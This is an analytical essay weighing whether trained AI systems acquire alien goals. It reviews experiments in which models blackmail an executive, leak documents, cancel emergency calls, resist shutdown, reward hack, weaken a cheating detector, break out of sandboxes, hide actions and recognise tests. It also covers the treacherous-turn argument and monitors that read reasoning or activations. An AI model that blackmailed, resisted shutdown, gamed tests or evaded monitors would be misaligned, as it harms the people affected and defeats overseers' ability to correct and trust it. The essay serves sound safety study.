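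Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that training gives AI systems alien goals. The three founders of the AI company Mechanize point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Evolution is thus like an engineer who can adjust the learning algorithm but not the data it learns from, and who would therefore find the results hard to predict. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour, so among biological processes it most resembles learning within a lifetime. A person who grows up in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral, for example, will very probably come to agree, and in that case, they write, "you do get what you train for".

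This is a good objection to the analogy, but it does not show that training behaviour also determines motive. Gradient descent can reach every parameter, but only the error or the score guides it. If two settings of the parameters produced the same behaviour throughout training, the score would not favour the one with the kinder motive. The algorithm may lean towards simpler solutions, but nobody knows whether kindness is the simpler one. Alexander's child also learns within a lifetime, and some children learn only to avoid getting caught. Upbringing works as well as it does partly because infants already have human drives, such as the wish to belong, which a network with random parameters lacks.

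Another critique, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, proposes that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals for a trait than like natural selection. Dog breeders wanted friendly dogs and mostly got them, because they chose the trait deliberately and could correct their course in the next generation. They also unintentionally produced dogs with bad hips and breathing trouble. If training is like breeding, developers should expect to get roughly what they select for, along with some surprises. That is much less frightening than the book's conclusion, unless a small surprise would be fatal in a very powerful system.

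Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it directly and instead produced desires that usually led to it. By contrast, Pope argues, human values appear on almost every page of a language model's training text, so the model already has a concept of what developers would like it to care about, and training can use that concept.

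Yudkowsky and Soares reply in another supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, that even if a model had an excellent concept of goodness, nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue one particular concept of its own. They distinguish the "mask" a model wears in a conversation from the machinery that selects the mask. Dung used the same distinction against Railton, between understanding morality and wanting to act on it, and it is just as sound here. It shows that having the concept of goodness is not enough, but not that training will fail to make a model pursue it. A goal that the model can already represent must be easier to instill than one it cannot.

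The comparison with evolution therefore only weakly supports the claim that alien goals are nearly inevitable. The human starting point may be more or less reassuring depending on how developers train future systems. simonskade, in *[Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, says that learning from human reasoning probably explains much of why present models are mostly nice, but warns that it may matter less as reinforcement learning continues. A system that spends most of its training solving coding problems might come to pursue whatever helped to solve them.

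### Alien drives or human ones

Both sides appeal to the same record of misbehaviour. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case that they think reveal alien drives:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, faked legal documents and left itself secret notes.
- Several models chose to let a man die in an invented scenario.
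- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, for example by returning the answers that the tests expected instead of solving the problem.
- Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began flattering its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users in delusions, and in a few cases towards suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is human. Hitler was a person, and people blackmail each other, cheat in examinations and flatter those who can reward them, so in their view the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare, just as wild antisemitism is rare among the people one meets, and they argue that no observation could refute the book's theory.

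Part of this dispute is about what "alien" means. A mind that blackmails someone to stay in operation has a motive that every human understands, which puts it at the least alien end of the range. Yudkowsky and Soares use "alien" to mean that the drives are not the ones the developers intended and would lead somewhere unexpected if the system became powerful. The same model can fit both descriptions, just as a clerk who embezzles has ordinary human motives that are not the ones the firm hired him for.

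Some of their other examples are harder to call human. Conversations between two models can drift into gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote tortured prose that other models rated highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assigned to protect players in Minecraft, repeatedly walled them into a small box. These cases suggest that the minds behind the fluent text work in unfamiliar ways, but that does not mean they have alien goals. The Minecraft case comes closest to showing an alien goal, since a box does keep a player safe from monsters. But it is King Midas's mistake again, and it could come as easily from a poor grasp of what protection is for as from a desire to box people in.

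The delusion cases are the most troubling because ignorance does not explain them. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that ChatGPT will say it is harmful to encourage a psychotic person, and then encourage one over a long conversation. They infer that it may be pursuing something other than the user's good, perhaps a particular kind of user satisfaction. They also allow that the model may in some sense lose access to its knowledge during the conversation. The experiments matter because we cannot tell from a list of incidents which explanation is right.

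### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports the best-known experiments, which tested 16 models from several developers in 2025. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled email for an invented company and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to replace Alex with another system. In the main version, the researchers also told the model that its primary goal was to serve American interests, but the company was turning to a global outlook. In a separate story, Alex could leak defence blueprints to a rival firm that shared its assigned goal. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows how often six of the models misbehaved.

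| Model | Blackmail, with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat alone | Leaking blueprints, with a conflicting goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model attempted blackmail, and one model leaked the blueprints in one of 100 runs. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to emergency services. Most models canceled it at least some of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs.

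Anthropic acknowledges that these scenarios were artificial. The researchers revised the stories repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They blocked other solutions by making the rest of the board unreachable and adding that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. They called the lethal scenario extremely contrived, and they knew of no such behaviour in ordinary use.

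The most thorough criticism of research on scheming AI comes from twelve members of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming AI: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory, and language that assumes beliefs and desires. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 was said to have tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle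 meant to keep out machines. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.

The complaint about missing controls does not apply to the blackmail tests, since Anthropic ran controls and published the rates for every model, but the complaint about contrivance does. The scenario combines an affair, a deadline and an unreachable board, as a thriller might, and a system trained to continue text has learned from many thrillers. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who can improvise a convincing gangster, and nobody would infer from such a performance that the actor wants to hurt people.

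That comparison is more reassuring about motive than about harm, because an AI agent playing a role may have a real email account, while an actor's gun isn't loaded. But the question here is about motive, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning. They write that a model that plays a sea captain does not become one, so a model that plays a friendly assistant may not be kind underneath. Their argument also implies that a model may not be ruthless underneath when it plays a cornered blackmailer.

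An Anthropic experiment provides evidence against the idea that Opus 4 had a settled goal. Researchers gave the model eight goals, one at a time, in four opposing pairs. It leaked documents under every goal, at rates ranging from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was individual autonomy. It leaked in 57% of runs when the goal was to serve American interests and in 60% when it was to share benefits globally. A mind with its own fixed view of world affairs would not have leaked so readily for both.

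The runs with a threat but no assigned goal are better evidence of a tendency of the model itself. Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of them, although its replacement was supposed to have the same aims, and some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, from a mistaken belief that the company needed the model, or from suspicion that the scenario was not real. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed almost none of this behavior, so training a language model does not always produce it.

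Anthropic now thinks the main cause of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). If so, the models were behaving as human authors expect machines to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, never resorting to blackmail. However, they warn that training on situations very similar to a test can suppress the behaviour there without changing it elsewhere.

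Newer models have failed in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. These failures do not point to a common goal, since helping a whistleblower and helping a fraudster would be an odd pair of aims for a single agent, though both are familiar human behaviors.

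### When a narrow lesson spreads

Other research changes the training itself and observes the effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model's answers included malicious advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Another copy of GPT-4o, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, did not become generally malicious.

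A bug is just as insecure in a classroom exercise, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about the writer. Someone who hides flaws in a stranger's program is probably a bad person, and the training seems to have made that kind of character more likely in every conversation. This favours Barnett and colleagues' view that the drives are human ones, since a villain is a human idea. It is also alarming, because nobody asked the model to behave like one. But if training a model in one bad behaviour brings out others, the same may be true of good behaviours, and training it to be honest and careful in many small matters might make it decent in others. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about masks is an objection to this hope.

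Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with imagined criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

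In both experiments, the model learned more than the habit that earned the reward. It also seems to have learned what sort of agent would have that habit, and this depended on how the situation was described. The boat-racing system that circled for points had no concept of such an agent, so it learned only to circle. Developers can therefore influence what a language model infers from its training through how they describe the situation, as well as through what they reward. However, researchers set up both failures deliberately, and neither experiment shows how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

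### Measured values and refusals to shut down

If models have goals of their own, their choices should be consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested this by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives, and then looking for a utility function that fitted their choices. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. No such function fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better than smaller models' choices did. Some of the resulting values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States.

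No developer intended that ranking, and hardly anyone would endorse it on reflection, but a pattern of answers to a questionnaire is not yet an alien goal. A goal would also show in what the system tries to bring about when it acts, and nobody has observed GPT-4o acting to trade some lives for others. The answers may not be stable either. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express can shift with small changes in how researchers present the choice. This is consistent with a model that has no settled preference but is required to give an answer.

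Researchers use shutdown tests to see whether a model acts on a goal. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then told the model clearly that shutting down took priority over the problems, and it stopped interfering.

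Summerfield and colleagues think that such results seem threatening largely because of the story around them. If a model were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, it might waver between them, and nobody would see a threat to humanity. A model told both to finish its task and to stop faces the same kind of conflict. Their comparison explains the 79 runs well, since the model had no clear instruction about whether finishing or stopping took priority. It explains the other 7 less well, but even those need not involve a wish to survive. Reinforcement learning had rewarded o3 for finishing problems, and a strong habit of finishing would produce the same interference.

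### Newer models and real systems

By 2026 such behaviour had affected real organisations as well as invented ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

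Confusion is a weaker excuse for a later incident. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had also switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses on its public models.

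An assigned task, pursued too far, would be enough to explain these events. This is still misalignment, and perhaps the kind that matters most in practice, since an agent that ignores the limits of its task can do damage without having any other goal. Its goal is closer to Midas's than to the paperclip maximiser's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests of the model, raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the greater uncertainty that followed such incidents.

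The newest results are better. In a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems, Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios. About five months later, the same company's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Such a fast drop looks more like a habit that developers can train away than a deep purpose. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside reader, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from misalignment remains low.

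### Alien, human-like or not yet goals

On this evidence, most misbehaviour in present models does not come from stable final goals. A goal, even in the thin sense, keeps a system steering towards the same result when circumstances change, but in these experiments the result changed too. Opus 4 served opposite causes, o3 stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions became clear, and the same cheating led to malice or to little else, depending on whether someone had permitted it. The most stable tendencies seem to be finishing the task, pleasing the user and, in some models, staying in operation.

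When the models' behaviour has a recognisable character, it is mostly human. They blackmail and flatter far more often than they pursue anything like counting grains of sand, and Barnett and colleagues are right about that. But this evidence comes from systems that began by imitating people, so it is a weaker guide to successors that have learned mainly from reinforcement. Such training might strengthen the tendency, already seen in these models, to go beyond the limits of a task. It would be warranted to fear that later systems could acquire firmer goals that nobody chose, but the experiments do not support the belief that present systems already conceal such goals.

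Human-like goals would not necessarily be safe. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. A commenter on the essay objects that there would be a high risk of disaster if any one human became superintelligent, because that person would probably have selfish preferences that others do not share. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, since sadists and sociopaths have human preferences too. People hope for AI systems with values closer to those of an unusually decent person, and imitating human writing in general would not reliably produce such values.

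Somewhat alien motives would not always be dangerous, either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they would be a serious problem in a system that pursued its own long-term plans for the world, but that developers can aim instead for systems that follow instructions safely. The safety of such a system depends on how it responds to instructions and to opportunities to seize power, and those responses need not work as they do in a person. Image classifiers already make mistakes that no human would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep a smarter-than-human system from taking control. People can correct a classifier after it mistakes a turtle for a rifle, but they might not be able to correct a system that had taken control.

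## Whether good behaviour can count against the fear

Every day, millions of people use AI systems in situations that never came up in training, and Barnett and colleagues observe that people rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. This record seems to be evidence that the systems have no such aim, but it is weaker evidence if a system with alien goals might behave just as well while it was too weak to get what it wanted by other means. On the other hand, if people who hold the fear could explain away any record, that would be a reason to doubt the fear.

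### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how a good record could mislead people. Bostrom imagines AI spreading through transport, industry and the military over several decades. Accidents happen, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Smarter trucks then crash less often, and more precise weapons kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Eventually a research group develops a much more general system and tests it in a sealed environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out, with disastrous results.

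Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter, but starts pursuing its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. Its goals may have been the same all along. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains the change by the agent's incentives. A weak agent may do best by trading and cooperating with others, but a strong one can take what it wants and resist anyone who tries to shut it down. Similarly, an employee who despises the firm but needs the salary may be courteous until he wins the lottery.

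The AI need not care about its own survival. Bostrom suggests that it might expect its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could then malfunction on purpose, in a way that made the programmers think they had learned something important and trust the next system more.

A treacherous turn can also happen without any deception at the start. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers, being pleasant and earning money, and it gets better at all of these as it becomes more capable. Then it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it had nothing to hide, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong.

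### Danaher's comparison with belief in God

An obvious reply to Bostrom's argument is that we could test the system thoroughly before releasing it. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, calls this the "empirical testing" objection. He argues that Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to block it in the same way that some religious philosophers block an argument against God. Danaher is sympathetic to worries about AI and says he wants to "debug" the argument, not ridicule it.

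The argument against God begins with suffering. A perfectly good and all-powerful being would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. This suffering does not seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't, and such a God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from "does not seem to" to "probably doesn't". They argue that humans know only some of the possible goods, and have no reason to think these are typical of the rest. God may therefore have a reason we cannot see.

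According to Danaher, Bostrom uses the same reasoning in the opposite direction. His critics infer that an AI that seems benevolent in many tests probably is, and he replies that a much more intelligent mind could have long-term plans we would fail to detect. In both cases, someone defends a belief about a superior mind by denying that our observations are a good guide to its intentions.

This defence can prove too much. Suppose a sceptical theist walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. The theist should obviously help. But if suffering that looks pointless may serve a hidden good, the theist cannot be confident that helping is right. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom, who suggests that an AI might deliberately fail difficult tests to hide its abilities. If so, a dangerous system might already exist. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car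 and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, which might have been biding their time.

He then sets out a short argument against the treacherous turn:

1. If an idea commits us to absurd beliefs, we should abandon or revise it.
2. The treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs.
3. Therefore, we should abandon or revise it.

Danaher takes the first premise to be fairly uncontroversial and gives two reasons for the second. First, the treacherous turn would make us distrust inferences from a machine's past performance to its future performance, which engineers make constantly and successfully. Second, it raises for AI alone a doubt that nobody lives by, Hume's doubt about whether past sunrises give us any reason to expect another tomorrow. If the argument works, AI could still be dangerous, but critics could not dismiss careful testing merely by mentioning a treacherous turn.

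The comparison with Hume is the weaker reason. His doubt applies to every regularity in nature and gives no particular reason to expect that the sun will fail to rise. The treacherous turn does give a particular reason to doubt that good behaviour will continue, because an agent that knows about a test may have a motive to pass it. Similarly, a driving examiner who sees a learner keep to the speed limit can wonder whether the learner does so when alone, without doubting induction in general.

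Danaher later conceded that he had pushed the other reason too far. In a summary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he reports an objection from the researcher Kaj Sotala, who thought we knew enough about how existing AI systems worked to be confident that none had reached this point. Danaher still thinks we would not know what to look for as the systems improved. Sotala's reassurance was also easier to give about Watson than about a language model with billions of parameters that nobody chose individually.

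On the other side, Danaher also argues that if Bostrom is right about treacherous turns, Bostrom may not be worried enough, and perhaps we should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system is already deceiving us. The benefits of AI would be a poor reason to continue, since a system could provide them for years before turning on us. Suspicion of an AI is also easier to justify than suspicion of God, because we would see a boxed AI only in a few artificial settings, while believers think God made everything, so the whole world is evidence of his intentions.

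Danaher declines to choose between the two arguments. He thinks the debate needs to settle how much weight to give a merely possible scenario. Both arguments are strongest against someone who thinks good behaviour is no evidence at all, but Bostrom's scenario does not require that view.

### Whether anything could refute the fear

Barnett and colleagues make a more hostile version of this criticism in their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory about how AI learns must make some testable predictions about present systems. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, it is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that in practice no observation could show it was wrong. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, but then maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along,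 an approach Barnett and colleagues consider closer to theology than to science.

Their main example is a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, which could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone. The poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence that the colleague wants to kill people, even though many goals could lead a person to share cookies and someone could say that most of those goals are not generous. They think the same is true of the theory that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous plans.

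Still, a hypothesis can be true even if it is hard to test. One commenter on the essay argues that the case for AI risk has to rest partly on logic because the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Nobody can safely test what an AI would do if it could overpower humanity. The opposite prediction, that systems that behave well now will still behave well when they are powerful, is equally hard to test in advance. This difficulty is a reason for both sides to be less confident, so it weakens the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster, more than that of someone who thinks the chance is one in ten.

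People are sometimes right to suspect hidden motives. An intelligence service does not clear a recruit just because she works hard and keeps secrets, since a foreign agent would do the same. We trust a colleague who brings in homemade cookies because we know a lot about people who bake for their colleagues, and because a poisoner would gain little and probably go to prison. We know much less about new kinds of minds. But intelligence services know that foreign agents exist, because they have caught some. Nobody has yet caught an AI system carrying out a long-term plan against humanity, so we should start out less suspicious of AI systems than intelligence services are of recruits.

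The fear also implies some predictions that people can check. In a passage that Danaher quotes, Bostrom allows for a short period in which an AI has thought of deceiving people but has not yet hidden the fact. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to gain power gradually, passing through a stage when, like Microsoft, it would be hard to switch off but unable to take over the world. If they are right about this, and some systems develop goals worth hiding, we should see many clumsy attempts at deception before any skilful ones.

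Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, adds that current systems still seem relatively bad at this and have left plenty of evidence in their logs and written reasoning. These attempts do not show that the systems have alien final goals, since an agent that broke a rule to finish a task could hide the breach for the same reason. But the fear of a treacherous turn would be less plausible if AI systems had become this capable without ever trying to hide anything.

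Barnett and colleagues could welcome these discoveries, because they think developers can make AI safe by finding problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while an AI is too weak to win a conflict, and that the method must work the first time developers use it on an AI that could win. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary. A gradual increase in power would give developers more chances to learn, but an AI's behaviour when it could win only some small conflicts might still be a poor guide to its behaviour when it could win any conflict.

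### How much a good record should change an estimate

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can show how much good behaviour is worth. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has hidden alien goals, and then the system passes a safety test. Let *H* mean that it has such goals and *G* that it behaves well in the test. The new probability is:

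P(*H* | *G*) = P(*G* | *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*G* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*G* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such systems have hidden alien goals. If each of the other 900 has a 99% chance of passing, about 891 of them will pass. If each of the 100 has a 90% chance, because it is good at hiding its goals, about 90 of them will pass too. Of the 981 that pass, 90 have hidden alien goals, so the estimate falls only from 10% to about 9.2%. But if systems with such goals pass only half the time, 50 of the 941 that pass have them, and the estimate falls to about 5.3%.

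The same assumptions determine what a failed test would mean:

| Chance that a system with hidden alien goals passes | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 52.6% |
| 1 | 10.1% | 0% |

In the first two rows, a pass lowers the estimate and a failure raises it. If misbehaviour is evidence for hidden alien goals, then good behaviour must be evidence against them, although it may be much weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares count several incidents of misbehaviour in favour of their theory, so they must also count the occasions when nothing went wrong as some evidence against it.

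The last row describes the hypothesis that a system deceives perfectly. Passing a test cannot count against this hypothesis and even favours it slightly, since harmless systems sometimes fail, but a single failure refutes it. Anyone who assumes perfect deception when a system behaves well and clumsy deception when it behaves badly therefore holds an unfalsifiable view.

The figures in the right-hand column are too high for real systems. They are based on the assumption that only 1% of systems without hidden alien goals would fail, but real models also misbehave because they are confused, playing a role or too eager to finish a task. If these causes produced failures as often as hidden goals did, a failure would not change the estimate.

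A long record of good behaviour is not always much stronger evidence than a short one. If a system with hidden alien goals had an independent one in ten chance of giving itself away in each test, passing ten tests would lower a 10% estimate that it has such goals to about 4%. But a system that can recognise one test and behave well in it can probably do the same in the other nine. Likewise, millions of ordinary conversations are strong evidence about how AI systems behave in such conversations, but they may be little help in predicting what a system would do with an opportunity it has never had.

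How strongly today's good behaviour counts as evidence against the fear therefore depends on how well today's systems could hide bad goals. Rein observes that they are still poor at concealment, which suggests that their good behaviour is some evidence. It will be weaker evidence if they get better at hiding their goals.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model with something to hide could hide it more easily if it knew when people were testing it. AI systems now commonly recognise that they may be undergoing a test, which is called evaluation awareness. During Anthropic's behavioural audits, an investigator examined models' internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. According to cheema, this awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier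 models. cheema finds the wording of these results confusing, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

A test can still be informative when the model knows it is being tested. A conscientious driver may notice a speed camera and keep driving at the same speed. The important property is what cheema calls "evaluation invariance", behaving the same way whether or not one believes there is a test. A model could be highly aware of tests and still be perfectly invariant, but Anthropic's published figures do not settle whether Mythos 5.2 is.

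This uncertainty already affects how experts interpret good news. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, both the institute and Anthropic found that it was the most aggressive of the models they examined. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models did better. The reason could be better training or greater awareness of the test. The test results fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for how the newer models would behave outside a test.

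Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss as evidence than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model with hidden goals that suspects a test has a reason to behave well but no obvious reason to behave badly.

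### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for evidence that does not depend on behaviour. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI can read it. But this written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than they expected. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

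Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is computing, regardless of what it writes. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one step of the calculation to the next. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in ordinary language, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have preserved. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

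Other tools detect a single kind of activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task, and describes detectors that can pick it up as the cheating happens. Such a detector would help catch a model that cheated and then wrote an innocent account of its work, but it would not reveal a goal that the model had not yet acted on.

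Demand for such tools is growing. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but according to Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026, the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable, which Lindsey thinks makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

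Even an imperfect internal check could add a good deal to a behavioural test. Suppose that, after the first test had lowered the estimate to 9.2%, an internal check cleared 99% of the systems without hidden alien goals but missed half of those with them. Passing this check as well would lower the estimate to about 4.9%, provided that the systems best at passing the first test were not also the best at passing the second. But the same systems might be good at passing both. Bostrom warns, in a passage quoted by Danaher, that a sufficiently intelligent AI might realise that people were monitoring its thoughts and change them accordingly. In the case of the happy sponsor, there would be no deceptive thought to find until the AI had the idea of using electrodes.

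How often such tools miss hidden goals is also unknown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the misalignment was already known. AI agents that used the tool investigated the model more successfully than agents without it. But a goal that arose by accident might look quite different inside the model, and nobody has a confirmed example to test the tools on.

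## Whether alien goals would lead a mind to harm people

Some alien goals would harm people directly. A mind that wanted to rule could not do so without harming others, and a mind that wanted smiling faces might do terrible things to get them. But most of the goals that the orthogonality thesis allows have nothing to do with people. A mind that wanted to count the grains of sand on Boracay, for example, would bear nobody any ill will. The usual reason for fearing such a mind is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as survival and resources.

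### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they would have unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea in the 2012 paper that also set out the orthogonality thesis. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, inventing technology and acquiring resources. All of these would help the sand-counter, which would stop counting sand if someone switched it off or changed its goal to counting shells. More cameras and computers would let it keep rechecking its total.

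Bales and colleagues explain that this could hurt people because an AI system might compete with them for resources, or disempower them so that they could not interfere. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates the competition with two people, one who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but they will conflict if there is too little energy for both projects.

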